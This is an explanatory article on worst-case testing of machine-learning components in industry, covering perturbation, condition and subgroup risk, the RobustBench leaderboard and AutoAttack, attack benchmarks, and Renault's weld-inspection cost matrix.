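# Testing the worst case in industrial machine learning: research benchmarks and what deployment needs

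## What a worst-case test of a machine-learning component measures

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Industrial firms use such models to inspect welds, score loan applications, detect obstacles and interpret commands. They buy or install a component, which consists of a trained model and the handling of its input and output, built into a larger product or process. According to *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), an industrial vision model's input depends on the lens, sensor timing, image processing and resizing, so a new exposure setting can alter the model's answers even if nobody has changed the application's code.

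Developers usually judge a component by its average-case performance, the expected score on inputs drawn as they occur in use. A buyer also needs to know how badly the component does where it does worst. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection line whose defect detector agreed with the true state of the product about 85% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on one variant, a white hood whose lit button icons resembled surface defects. A plant that switched to making mostly white hoods would get much less than 85%. Where safety is at stake, engineers also derive a separate requirement for each component from the ways it could contribute to a hazard, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sets out. A good average does not meet such a requirement if the hazard comes from one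 kind of input.

### Counting the errors of a camera

Take a camera that sorts good parts from bad. Suppose 1,000 parts pass under it, 20 of them defective. A confusion matrix sets the camera's verdicts against the truth:

| | Camera rejects | Camera passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 defective parts | 17 | 3 |
| 980 good parts | 49 | 931 |

The 3 defective parts that the camera passed are false negatives, and the 49 good parts it scrapped are false positives. Its accuracy is 94.8% (948 of 1,000 parts), but a camera that passed every part would reach 98.0%. Accuracy is a poor guide when defects are rare, so the buyer will want the miss rate (3 of 20, or 15%) and the false-alarm rate (49 of 980, or 5%) separately. The labels also need checking. The system in *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) missed 6 of 96 defective parts, but most of its apparent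 false alarms were real, faint defects that the human inspectors had overlooked.

Most inspection models give each part a score, and someone at the factory picks the threshold above which the machine rejects a part. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate defective parts from good ones without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one. Say three defective parts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four good parts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The defective part scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92 (guessing gives 0.5). A threshold of 0.5 misses one of the three defective parts and a threshold of 0.35 catches all three, though both reject one of the four good parts. Researchers compute AUROC per image, to judge a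 whole part, or per pixel, to locate the defect, as *Multi-AD* (2026) explains. Either way, AUROC is an average over pairs, and a factory still has to choose a threshold using its own parts, as *Flow Mismatching* (2026) notes for its own detector.

### Worst over which set

"Worst case" has no meaning until somebody names the set over which to take the worst. Write $f$ for the component, $x$ for an image, $y$ for the correct verdict and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss: 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, or a cost in euros if a missed defect costs more than a wasted part. Write $P$ for the mix of parts and images that production delivers. The average loss is

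$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

which for the camera above is 0.052.

Research on robustness mostly uses small changes to a given image. Let $S(x)$, the perturbation set, contain every image that differs from $x$ by no more than a fixed amount, for example every pixel shifted by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the corresponding loss as

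$$R_{\text{pert}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

$R_{\text{pert}}$ takes the worst case over changes to each image but averages over images, so a camera can have a low $R_{\text{pert}}$ and still fail on every white part. With a 0-or-1 loss, $1-R_{\text{pert}}$ is the share of images on which no allowed change produces an error. Testers estimate it with robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after the most damaging change that their attack finds.

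An engineer would more naturally ask about conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions under which a component should work. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, trace the idea to automated driving, where it covers such things as weather, geography and time of day, and note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system. An ODD has two parts: parameters with their permitted ranges, and the relations among the parameters. For the camera the parameters might be belt speed, lamp brightness and part type. One relation is that dim lamps need a longer exposure, which blurs a fast-moving part, so the highest permissible belt speed depends on the lamps. With $C$ for the set of conditions in the ODD and $P_c$ for the images that arise under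 condition $c$,

$$R_{\text{cond}} = \max_{c\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The weak point is $C$, which can be hard to specify. Christensen and colleagues consider some of the relations almost impossible to define in advance, and propose reconstructing the ODD from recorded data instead. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that engineers often turn to machine learning where they cannot specify the operating domain. Outside vehicles and aircraft, many testers do not try to specify it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reports that most audits of AI systems examine general properties without regard to the operating envelope, and argues that every such system should have an ODD.

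Subgroups are parts of normal production that share some describable feature, such as dull parts from one mould. Here size counts, because almost any model fails on some group of three images. With $\alpha$ for the smallest share of production that a group may have,

$$R_{\text{sub}}(\alpha) = \max_{G:\,P(G)\ge\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid (x,y)\in G\big].$$

At $\alpha=1$, $R_{\text{sub}}$ is the plain average, and it never falls as $\alpha$ shrinks. It treats rare conditions differently from $R_{\text{cond}}$. Suppose one part in 2,000 passes the camera while half the lamps are off for maintenance, and the camera errs on half of those parts. If maintenance lighting is in the ODD, $R_{\text{cond}}$ is at least 0.5, but the average barely changes. With $\alpha$ at 1%, these parts can make up at most a twentieth of any group, so they have little effect on $R_{\text{sub}}$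 either.

The last set contains anything that an attacker can send. Defining it requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A supplier who earns money per accepted part wants defective parts to pass and has no interest in good parts being rejected. That supplier may know the model or may only observe which parts come back; Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume full knowledge of the mechanism, as cryptographers do. The supplier can polish, paint or turn a part but cannot edit pixels. The formula for $R_{\text{pert}}$ still applies if $S(x)$ is replaced with everything the attacker could present in place of $x$. This new set differs from the set of small pixel changes, because a dab of paint changes pixels by far more than 8/255 and the supplier cannot produce a precise pattern of invisible pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that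 small-change tests match real threats poorly, but hold that a model which fails them will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks as well, a conjecture that still needs testing for attackers who can only handle the part.

### One model, several rankings

A model can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by several methods. Two of the results, in per cent:

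| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under attack | Stays correct under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 |
| On attacked images | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 |

The noise column counts only images that the model classified correctly without noise, which favors the attack-trained model. Multiplying it by the first column gives the share of all images that a model gets right both before and after the noise, which is about 92.6% for the ordinary model and 83.5% for the attack-trained one. The ordinary model is therefore the better choice for a buyer concerned only about mild sensor noise, although its accuracy under attack is zero. The noise in the table shifts each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.08, the same calculation gives 72.3% for the ordinary model and 82.1% for the attack-trained one, so the definition of the set must include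 the noise level.

Training on attacked images lowers accuracy on unchanged ones, a loss that research papers seldom state. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-hardened models with ordinary ones on unchanged images. Averaged within each of four test settings, the hardened models trailed the best ordinary model by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points. Some of that gap comes from weaker network designs. Against ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, the gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points. The tests used photograph collections, so the figures may not hold in a factory, but even a 3.5-point loss there would mean 35 more wrongly sorted parts in every 1,000.

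Average accuracy and accuracy on the worst subgroup can differ just as sharply. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. A model trained in the usual way to distinguish the two scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Training for the worst group, with a strong penalty against memorising the training images, raised that group's accuracy to 84.6%. It also lowered the average to 96.6%, so a buyer comparing only averages would have chosen the first model.

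Sagawa and colleagues had to list their groups beforehand. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) instead estimates the worst loss over all groups above a minimum share of the data, including groups defined by combinations of features. The paper applies this method to four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images up to 2013, the model with the lowest average loss was not the one with the lowest worst-subgroup loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the model with the lower worst-subgroup loss was right 56% of the time, against 51% for the other, and on African images 38% against 31%. Results from one data set do not prove that the worst-subgroup loss always predicts future performance better than the average loss does.

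### Rare inputs and shifted inputs

Parts half-lit by maintenance lighting are rare, but the line itself produces them, so performance on them counts toward the in-distribution worst case, which is the worst performance on inputs or conditions that normal operation produces, however rarely. The satellite images from 2016 to 2018 are a case of distribution shift, in which inputs arrive that are unlike those seen in development, such as a new alloy, a replaced lens or a land-use pattern that did not exist in 2013. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* that the cause may be an attacker or ordinary change in the world.

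An input can be shifted and still be inside the ODD, since an ODD may permit a lamp setting that no development image shows. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* warns that the limits written for the whole system do not always match the limits of the data, and that a component outside its ODD may perform worse without endangering anyone.

MVTec AD 2, a data set from the machine-vision software maker MVTec, can be used to measure how changes in lighting affect inspection by camera. It contains one test set under regular lighting and another of the same scenes under varied lighting, so a drop in score between them comes from the light. For a detector called MSFlow, the score for locating defects fell by 51.1%, according to *SuperAD* (2025). Whether the varied lighting counts as shift depends on the factory, since the light in a hall with skylights normally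 changes during the day.

A single score that combines lighting conditions can hide large losses under one of them. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results by condition for two versions of a detector. Under one altered lighting, the first version lost 5.07 points of image AUROC and the second only 1.72, but in locating defects the first lost 4.28 points and the second 9.26. The individual figures are noisy, with 4 to 12 normal images per cell. Changes in background can also lower scores. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced only the backgrounds in an older MVTec collection, popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points and sometimes changed places in the ranking. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) reports that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found results on real manufactured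 parts less stable than on such benchmarks, and no method that held up in every condition.

In a factory, unlike in a benchmark, engineers can change the conditions. The engineers on the hood line added lamps, moved them to reduce glare and shadow, fitted an anti-glare lens and retrained the model on images taken under the new lighting. In the notation above, they both shrank $C$ and improved $f$.

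### Searching for a failure and estimating how often it happens

Nobody can test every image, so a tester must either search for failures or sample inputs. A search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next input, with the aim of finding one that fails. Sampling draws inputs at random from a stated distribution and counts the failures. Carlini and colleagues show why sampling can miss a worst case: if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. They recommend search even where no attacker exists, because random variation is unlikely to cause a failure that a determined adversary cannot.

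A component that fails a worst-case test may still rarely fail under random noise. In the PRBench results above, search found a damaging change for essentially every image, while random noise of similar size caused the ordinary model to make errors on about 2.4% of the images it had right. The search result shows that failures exist close to essentially every input, which matters if someone is looking for them. Only the noise result helps estimate how many errors to expect from a noisy sensor. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that none exist, unless the search was strong.

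According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), search also tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the others unexplored. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and describes the probability as important for acceptance and certification. When failures are rare, testers can use importance sampling, which draws suspicious cases more often than they really occur and then gives them less weight to correct for this. The number of draws needed depends on the claim being tested, and it is large for very low failure rates.

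Sampling also depends on the operational profile, the frequency with which each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose defective parts are scarce, so a tester assembles a set in which half the parts are defective. The camera still catches 85% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, so about 94% of the parts it rejects are defective. On the line, where 2% of parts are defective, it rejects 66 parts in 1,000, and only 17 of those, about 26%, are defective.

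## RobustBench: how research measures worst-case robustness

RobustBench is a public leaderboard where researchers compare image classifiers built to resist attacks. The maintainers run each submitted model on a standard set of photographs, once unaltered and once after attacks have changed each photograph within a fixed limit, and publish both scores. The second score, robust accuracy, estimates $1-R_{\text{pert}}$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that a common test was needed because developers who evaluated their own defences often used attacks too weak to find the failures, so it was unclear which defences worked.

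### Searching for the worst change to one image

Take one photograph $x$ with correct label $y$. The tester wants an image in $S(x)$ that the model gets wrong. The 0-or-1 loss is no help in the search, because it stays at 0 until the model errs and gives no hint of which changes bring an error closer. Testers therefore substitute a smooth loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

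$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on attacked images. A tester needs only the inner part.

Exact solutions are out of reach for networks of useful size, so testers climb towards one in small steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the direction:

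$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$ then pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 out of 255, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. Four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

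The loss surface has many peaks, so PGD might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would find changes that raise the loss much higher. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 model. They reported 46% robust accuracy, and the stronger attacks now in use have lowered that to 44.04%.

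### Four attacks and the reason for each

Other models fared much worse when Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested them in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The loss is the more misleading of the two. Suppose a network gives its three leading classes the scores 10, 7 and 4, so that the first has a probability of about 95%. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its predictions, but it pushes the probability of the first class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and finds nothing. Researchers call this gradient masking, and a developer can cause it unintentionally.

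Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack in response, and RobustBench adopted it. The test runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

The first, APGD, is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size, so the tester cannot choose a bad one. It starts with steps of twice the permitted change, which let it explore the whole range. At set checkpoints (the first comes after step 22 in a 100-step run), if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

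The second attack repeats APGD with a loss designed to survive rescaling, the difference of logits ratio:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{m-z_y}{s_1-s_3}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, $m$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the scores 10, 7 and 4 the loss is $(7-10)/(10-4)=-0.5$, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss turns positive when a wrong class overtakes the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Across 43 models, changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy and 48.53% under APGD with the new loss.

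FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, instead of the greatest loss within a fixed limit. It still uses gradients, but it has worked on some models that mask them. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradients that mislead the first three attacks don't affect it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and uses the model's scores to decide which to keep.

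Three of the models that Croce and Hein re-tested on CIFAR-10 illustrate why they wanted such different methods. One is the model of Mądry and colleagues. Another comes from a 2019 paper on controlling a network's level sets. The third, from 2020, uses an activation rule called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer and makes the output jump. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

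| | Mądry and colleagues | Level-set network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| APGD, difference of logits ratio | 44.28 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 40.22 | 18.50 |
| Developers' own figure | 47.04 | 43.17 | 52.4 |

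A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have thought the level-set network almost immune, and one who used only FAB would have found no failures in the k-winners-take-all network. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks together gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those.

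### A failed attack as evidence

A successful attack on an image proves that the model is not robust there, because it produces an input that the model gets wrong. If the attack fails, either no harmful change exists or the attack missed it, and the tester cannot tell which from the result alone. Measured robust accuracy counts the image as robust in both cases, so it is an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

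The developers of the k-winners-take-all network reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one and got 7.40%. They tested further because Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had beaten the gradient-based attacks. This usually means that the gradients are misleading. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

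Carlini and colleagues go further and argue that a ready-made attack with default settings is never enough. They say the tester must study the defence, work out why existing attacks might fail on it, and build one that works. RobustBench compromises by running the same four attacks on every model and publishing, in a separate column, the lowest figure anyone has obtained by other means. The extra column affects the ranking. One model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have led the CIFAR-10 board in April 2026, but an attack adapted to its unusual layers cut the figure to 73.10%, which put it second. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used attack images they had made for the network it was based on.

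A lower bound on robust accuracy limits how far the true value can fall below AutoAttack's figure, and for some networks one can be proven mathematically. For one small network listed on RobustBench, a proof gives a lower bound of 32.24% and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 points. That network classifies only 44.73% of unchanged images correctly. For networks not designed for such proofs, the proven bounds are often far too low to be useful, and RobustBench reports only upper bounds.

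### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

On the main leaderboard, an attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255. In April 2026 the top model classified 93.68% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.71% under attack. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including 632 that it got wrong without any attack. The model dates from 2024, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. An ordinary model listed for comparison scored 94.78% on unchanged images and 0.0% under attack. The 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th of 99. In 2021 the leader scored 66.56% under attack.

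*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks the same network first. The paper also gives a small example of how a test that uses less compute can overstate a model's robustness. With a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100, its scores were about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard.

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a higher figure, 76.63%, for a network that contains random elements and has had no adversarial training. RobustBench would not list it. Its rules exclude models with random elements, models whose gradients are zero, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack works reliably on them. Randomness also changes what robust accuracy means, since the same image can pass on one run and fail on the next. The September paper used a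 version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages the gradient over 20 random draws at every step. Croce and Hein used the same averaging to retest nine published results for randomised models, and in seven the robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than the developers had reported. Croce and colleagues warn that even averaging may not be enough. The 76.63% and 73.71% figures therefore come from different tests, and the first is more likely to be revised down.

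### Averaging over corruptions

RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions, which are closer to what happens to a factory camera. Testers measure the model's accuracy on fixed, corrupted copies of the test images, without searching for harmful changes. The CIFAR-10 version has 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. The published score is the unweighted average over types and severities.

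A model that scores 95% on fourteen corruption types and 35% on fog averages 91%. A model that scores 90% on all fifteen ranks below it, though it would be the safer purchase for anyone whose camera's view is sometimes obscured by steam. The leaderboard estimates a mean over conditions, whereas $R_{\text{cond}}$ in the previous section takes the maximum. Croce and colleagues publish a breakdown by type and severity for the CIFAR-10 models, so a buyer can look up the worst result there, but only for the benchmark's list of conditions, which is not the plant's.

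### Testing the tests

AutoAttack uses a fixed set of four attacks from the many available, and a different set might work better. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, because the inventors of each new attack had claimed that it beat its predecessors under conditions they chose. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and its main results for 102 attacks on nine networks, with images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

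Every attack gets the same set of networks and the same allowance of queries, meaning passes forward or backward through the network. The software records the smallest harmful change found for each image. From these it draws a curve of robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve for attack $a$, let $A_*$ be the area under the curve that results from taking the best of all attacks on each image, and let $B$ be the area if no attack had found anything. The attack's optimality on that network is

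$$\frac{B-A_a}{B-A_*}.$$

An attack scores 0 if it finds nothing and 1 if it matches the pool's best result everywhere. The last two stages average this score over the networks and rank the attacks.

APGD, which makes up half of AutoAttack, is among the small group of attacks that did consistently well. More worrying for a company is that its performance depended on the software. One library's implementation reached an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the implementation in another library, ART, reached 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A quality engineer who installed the wrong package and followed the manual would get a reassuring figure for a fragile model, with nothing in the output to reveal the problem. The optimality score is also limited because it compares attacks only with the best of the pool,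 and the whole pool may have missed a weakness.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built on this score to assemble new combinations of attacks. They used 17 robust models to decide how many queries each attack should get, then tested the combinations on 13 others. Their attacks look for the smallest harmful change, so one run yields the whole curve. They also measured the size of a change in several ways. The limit of 8/255 on each pixel is an $\ell_\infty$ limit. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, and an $\ell_1$ limit to the sum of their absolute values, which permits large changes to a few pixels.

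With 12,000 queries per image and at the standard limits, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 comparisons (13 models, three kinds of limit). For $\ell_\infty$, the setting of the main leaderboard, they matched or beat it on only 5 of 13 models, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. This supports the leaderboard's headline figures, since a larger pool of attacks did not lower them noticeably. However, the pool contained only attacks that use gradients, so the result provides little evidence about models that mask them.

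The same study gives less support to the idea of a single ranking. When Scionis and colleagues varied the permitted change under $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by five places or more. The model that came first under $\ell_\infty$ over the whole curve came 16th under $\ell_2$. At the standard limits, its robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 66.5% under $\ell_\infty$ and 9.1% under $\ell_1$. Its developers had trained it to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes.

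Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a similar pattern for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Robust accuracy averaged over several kinds of change was 12.3 points lower than under $\ell_\infty$ alone, and under the worst kind it was 23.5 points lower. The paper's abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst, but its results put that gap at 11.2. Talluri also proposes a quick screening step to run before the slower attacks. One part measures how far apart the classes lie inside the network. It takes about a thirtieth as long as AutoAttack, and its ranking of the ten models had a rank correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack's. Another part checks for gradient masking and detected 92% of a dozen known cases.

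A cautious buyer should not lean on the screening results yet.

Several robust accuracies in Talluri's comparison do not match the leaderboard. For example, Talluri lists 64.58% for a network that has 60.73% on RobustBench, where the higher figure belongs to a larger network by the same team. With ten models, a few wrong rows can change a rank correlation considerably. The masking detector also treats a large average gradient as the warning sign, but the cross-entropy attack failed against the level-set network because the network's gradients had vanished. Two other signals in the tool might still detect such a network. The finding about different kinds of change is better supported, since Scionis and colleagues reached it independently.

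### What a product cannot hold fixed

A score of 73.71% depends on choices that RobustBench fixes for every model. Its CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square and show ten kinds of animal and vehicle in equal numbers. A weld camera produces far larger images. Most of the parts it photographs have no defect, and a defect may fill only a small corner of the image. Scores do not carry over even between photograph collections, because RobustBench sets the limit at 4/255 on ImageNet, half the CIFAR-10 value.

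The size of the allowed change is also a convention. Croce and colleagues adopted limits from the literature that leave the correct label unchanged. Those limits are sensible for a photograph of a ship, but they are unrelated to how much a plant's lamps fade between services. A factory would have to measure its own range, which would seldom be a uniform limit per pixel.

Robust accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose a camera sorts 1,000 parts perfectly, 20 of them defective, and an attack can make it pass every defective part but can't make it reject any good ones. Its robust accuracy is 98%, although under attack all the defective parts reach the customer. Croce and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer.

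The attacker on RobustBench has the complete model and can set each pixel individually. Whether anyone outside a laboratory has such access depends on the application. RobustBench also tests the model alone, whereas an installed component includes optics, image processing and perhaps an inspector who looks at doubtful parts. These can hide a weakness of the model or add one. Some would make the component ineligible for RobustBench, because a processing step that rounds its input coarsely can reduce the gradient to zero, which the rules forbid. A manufacturer who wants to test the component as installed therefore has to adapt the attacks to it, laborious work that RobustBench can avoid because of its rules.

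### The case for a fixed test

Defenders of the benchmark can accept all of this and still call it indispensable. Before AutoAttack, each team chose its own attack, and a weaker attack gave a higher robustness figure. One defence had claimed 66.9% but kept only 26.93% in the re-test, well below the 44.04% of the 2017 model it appeared to have overtaken. A company choosing a training method from the published figures would have chosen badly. If each company ran its own realistic tests, the old problem would return, because a figure from one plant's private images could not expose a false figure from another's.

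A fixed setting also lets researchers find out what improves robustness. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-28-10 networks, one trained with 1 million added synthetic images and the other with 20 million from a better image generator. Their robust accuracies are 60.73% and 67.31%, respectively. The training recipes differ in other ways as well, but the comparison would be meaningless if the two teams had tested with different attacks. Carlini and colleagues add that a precise limit makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, since one misclassified image within the limit counts against it.

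They also name aims that have little to do with whether a particular product is safe. One is to measure how far machine learning is from human perception. People do not mistake a ship for a frog when its pixels shift by 8/255, so a model that does evidently relies on something other than what people see. For that purpose, it does not matter that no real attacker could make the change or that the images are tiny. Another aim, already mentioned, is to guard against rare accidents by searching for failures. This aim is relevant to products, but the search covers only the changes that the tester allows.

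The evidence is mixed on how much an improvement on the leaderboard helps outside it. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy also tended to classify more images correctly on other versions of CIFAR-10, including corrupted ones, though many of these models were also better on the original images. However, training for robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes made models worse at recognising inputs that belong to none of their classes, which an inspection system needs to do when an unfamiliar part arrives. Croce and colleagues write that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in a real deployment. The leaderboard can help a manufacturer choose a training method or dismiss a supplier's claim that AutoAttack has refuted. To decide whether to accept a finished component, the manufacturer needs a perturbation set and an error cost taken from its own production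 line.

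## Renault weld inspection: a test protocol built from operating needs

The French carmaker Renault has published operating conditions and error costs for one of its inspection tasks. Cameras on its body lines photograph welding seams, and an operator checks the welds because the check has legal weight for the safety of the car's users. Renault wants a component that clears sound welds automatically, so that the operator has fewer to check. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), the company had already shown that this was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use the system, especially on critical welds. IRT SystemX is a French research institute and a founding member of Confiance.ai, a state-funded programme that developed methods for trustworthy industrial AI from 2021 to 2024.

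In 2025 the institute turned the task into a public competition. Its announcement, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, describes 22,851 photographs of three welding seams; 500 of the photographs show defects. The component returns OK for a sound weld, KO for a defective one and UNKNOWN if it cannot decide. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's later description of the task, *Renault Welding inspection*, adds that the operator reviews every image that does not get an OK. For a KO, the component should also show the operator where the defect is.

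The announcement includes a written ODD. Image brightness may range from 60 to 140 lumens, the seam may be rotated by up to 10° in either direction, and the part may be displaced by 5 mm, or about 100 pixels. Line vibration causes blur, which "can be variable". The component should return UNKNOWN for any image outside these conditions. The ODD does not define how the parameters combine, so it does not specify whether a blurred image is still acceptable in dim light.

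### What each mistake costs

In the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, last updated in July 2025, the organisers assign a cost to every combination of true state and verdict:

| | Verdict KO | Verdict OK | Verdict UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective weld | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Sound weld | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

They give the costs without a currency and weight them by seam (0.2 for one seam and 0.4 for each of the other two). The following calculations omit these weights.

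Take 10,000 welds with the dataset's defect rate, so that about 219 are defective and 9,781 are sound. A component that always answers OK passes 219 defects at 3,000 each and pays 0.4 for each sound weld, about 661,000 in all. One that always answers UNKNOWN costs 219 × 41 + 9,781 × 20, or about 205,000. Other components can be priced the same way:

| Component | Accuracy | Cost per 10,000 welds |
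|---|---|---|
| Always OK | 97.8% | 661,000 |
| Always KO | 2.2% | 299,000 |
| Always UNKNOWN | no verdicts | 205,000 |
| Misses 11 defects, no false alarms | 99.9% | 42,000 |
| Finds every defect, 219 false alarms | 97.8% | 16,000 |
| No errors | 100% | 9,700 |

Always answering OK costs more than three times as much as sending every weld to the operator. The component with 219 false alarms has the same accuracy as always answering OK but costs about a fortieth as much, because in this cost matrix one missed defect adds as much cost as 100 false alarms.

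The matrix also settles when a component should decline to answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a weld is defective. The expected cost of each answer is

$$R_{\text{OK}} = 0.4 + 2999.6\,p,\qquad R_{\text{UNK}} = 20 + 21\,p,\qquad R_{\text{KO}} = 30 - 3.6\,p.$$

OK has the lowest expected cost if the probability of a defect, $p$, is below about 0.0066, UNKNOWN from there up to about 0.41, and KO above that. So the component should pass a weld only if the chance of a defect is less than about 1 in 150. By the same threshold, if fewer than 0.66% of Renault's welds were defective, passing all of them without inspection would cost less than reviewing all of them. A manufacturer with a legal duty to inspect would presumably not accept that, so the cost matrix cannot be the only criterion.

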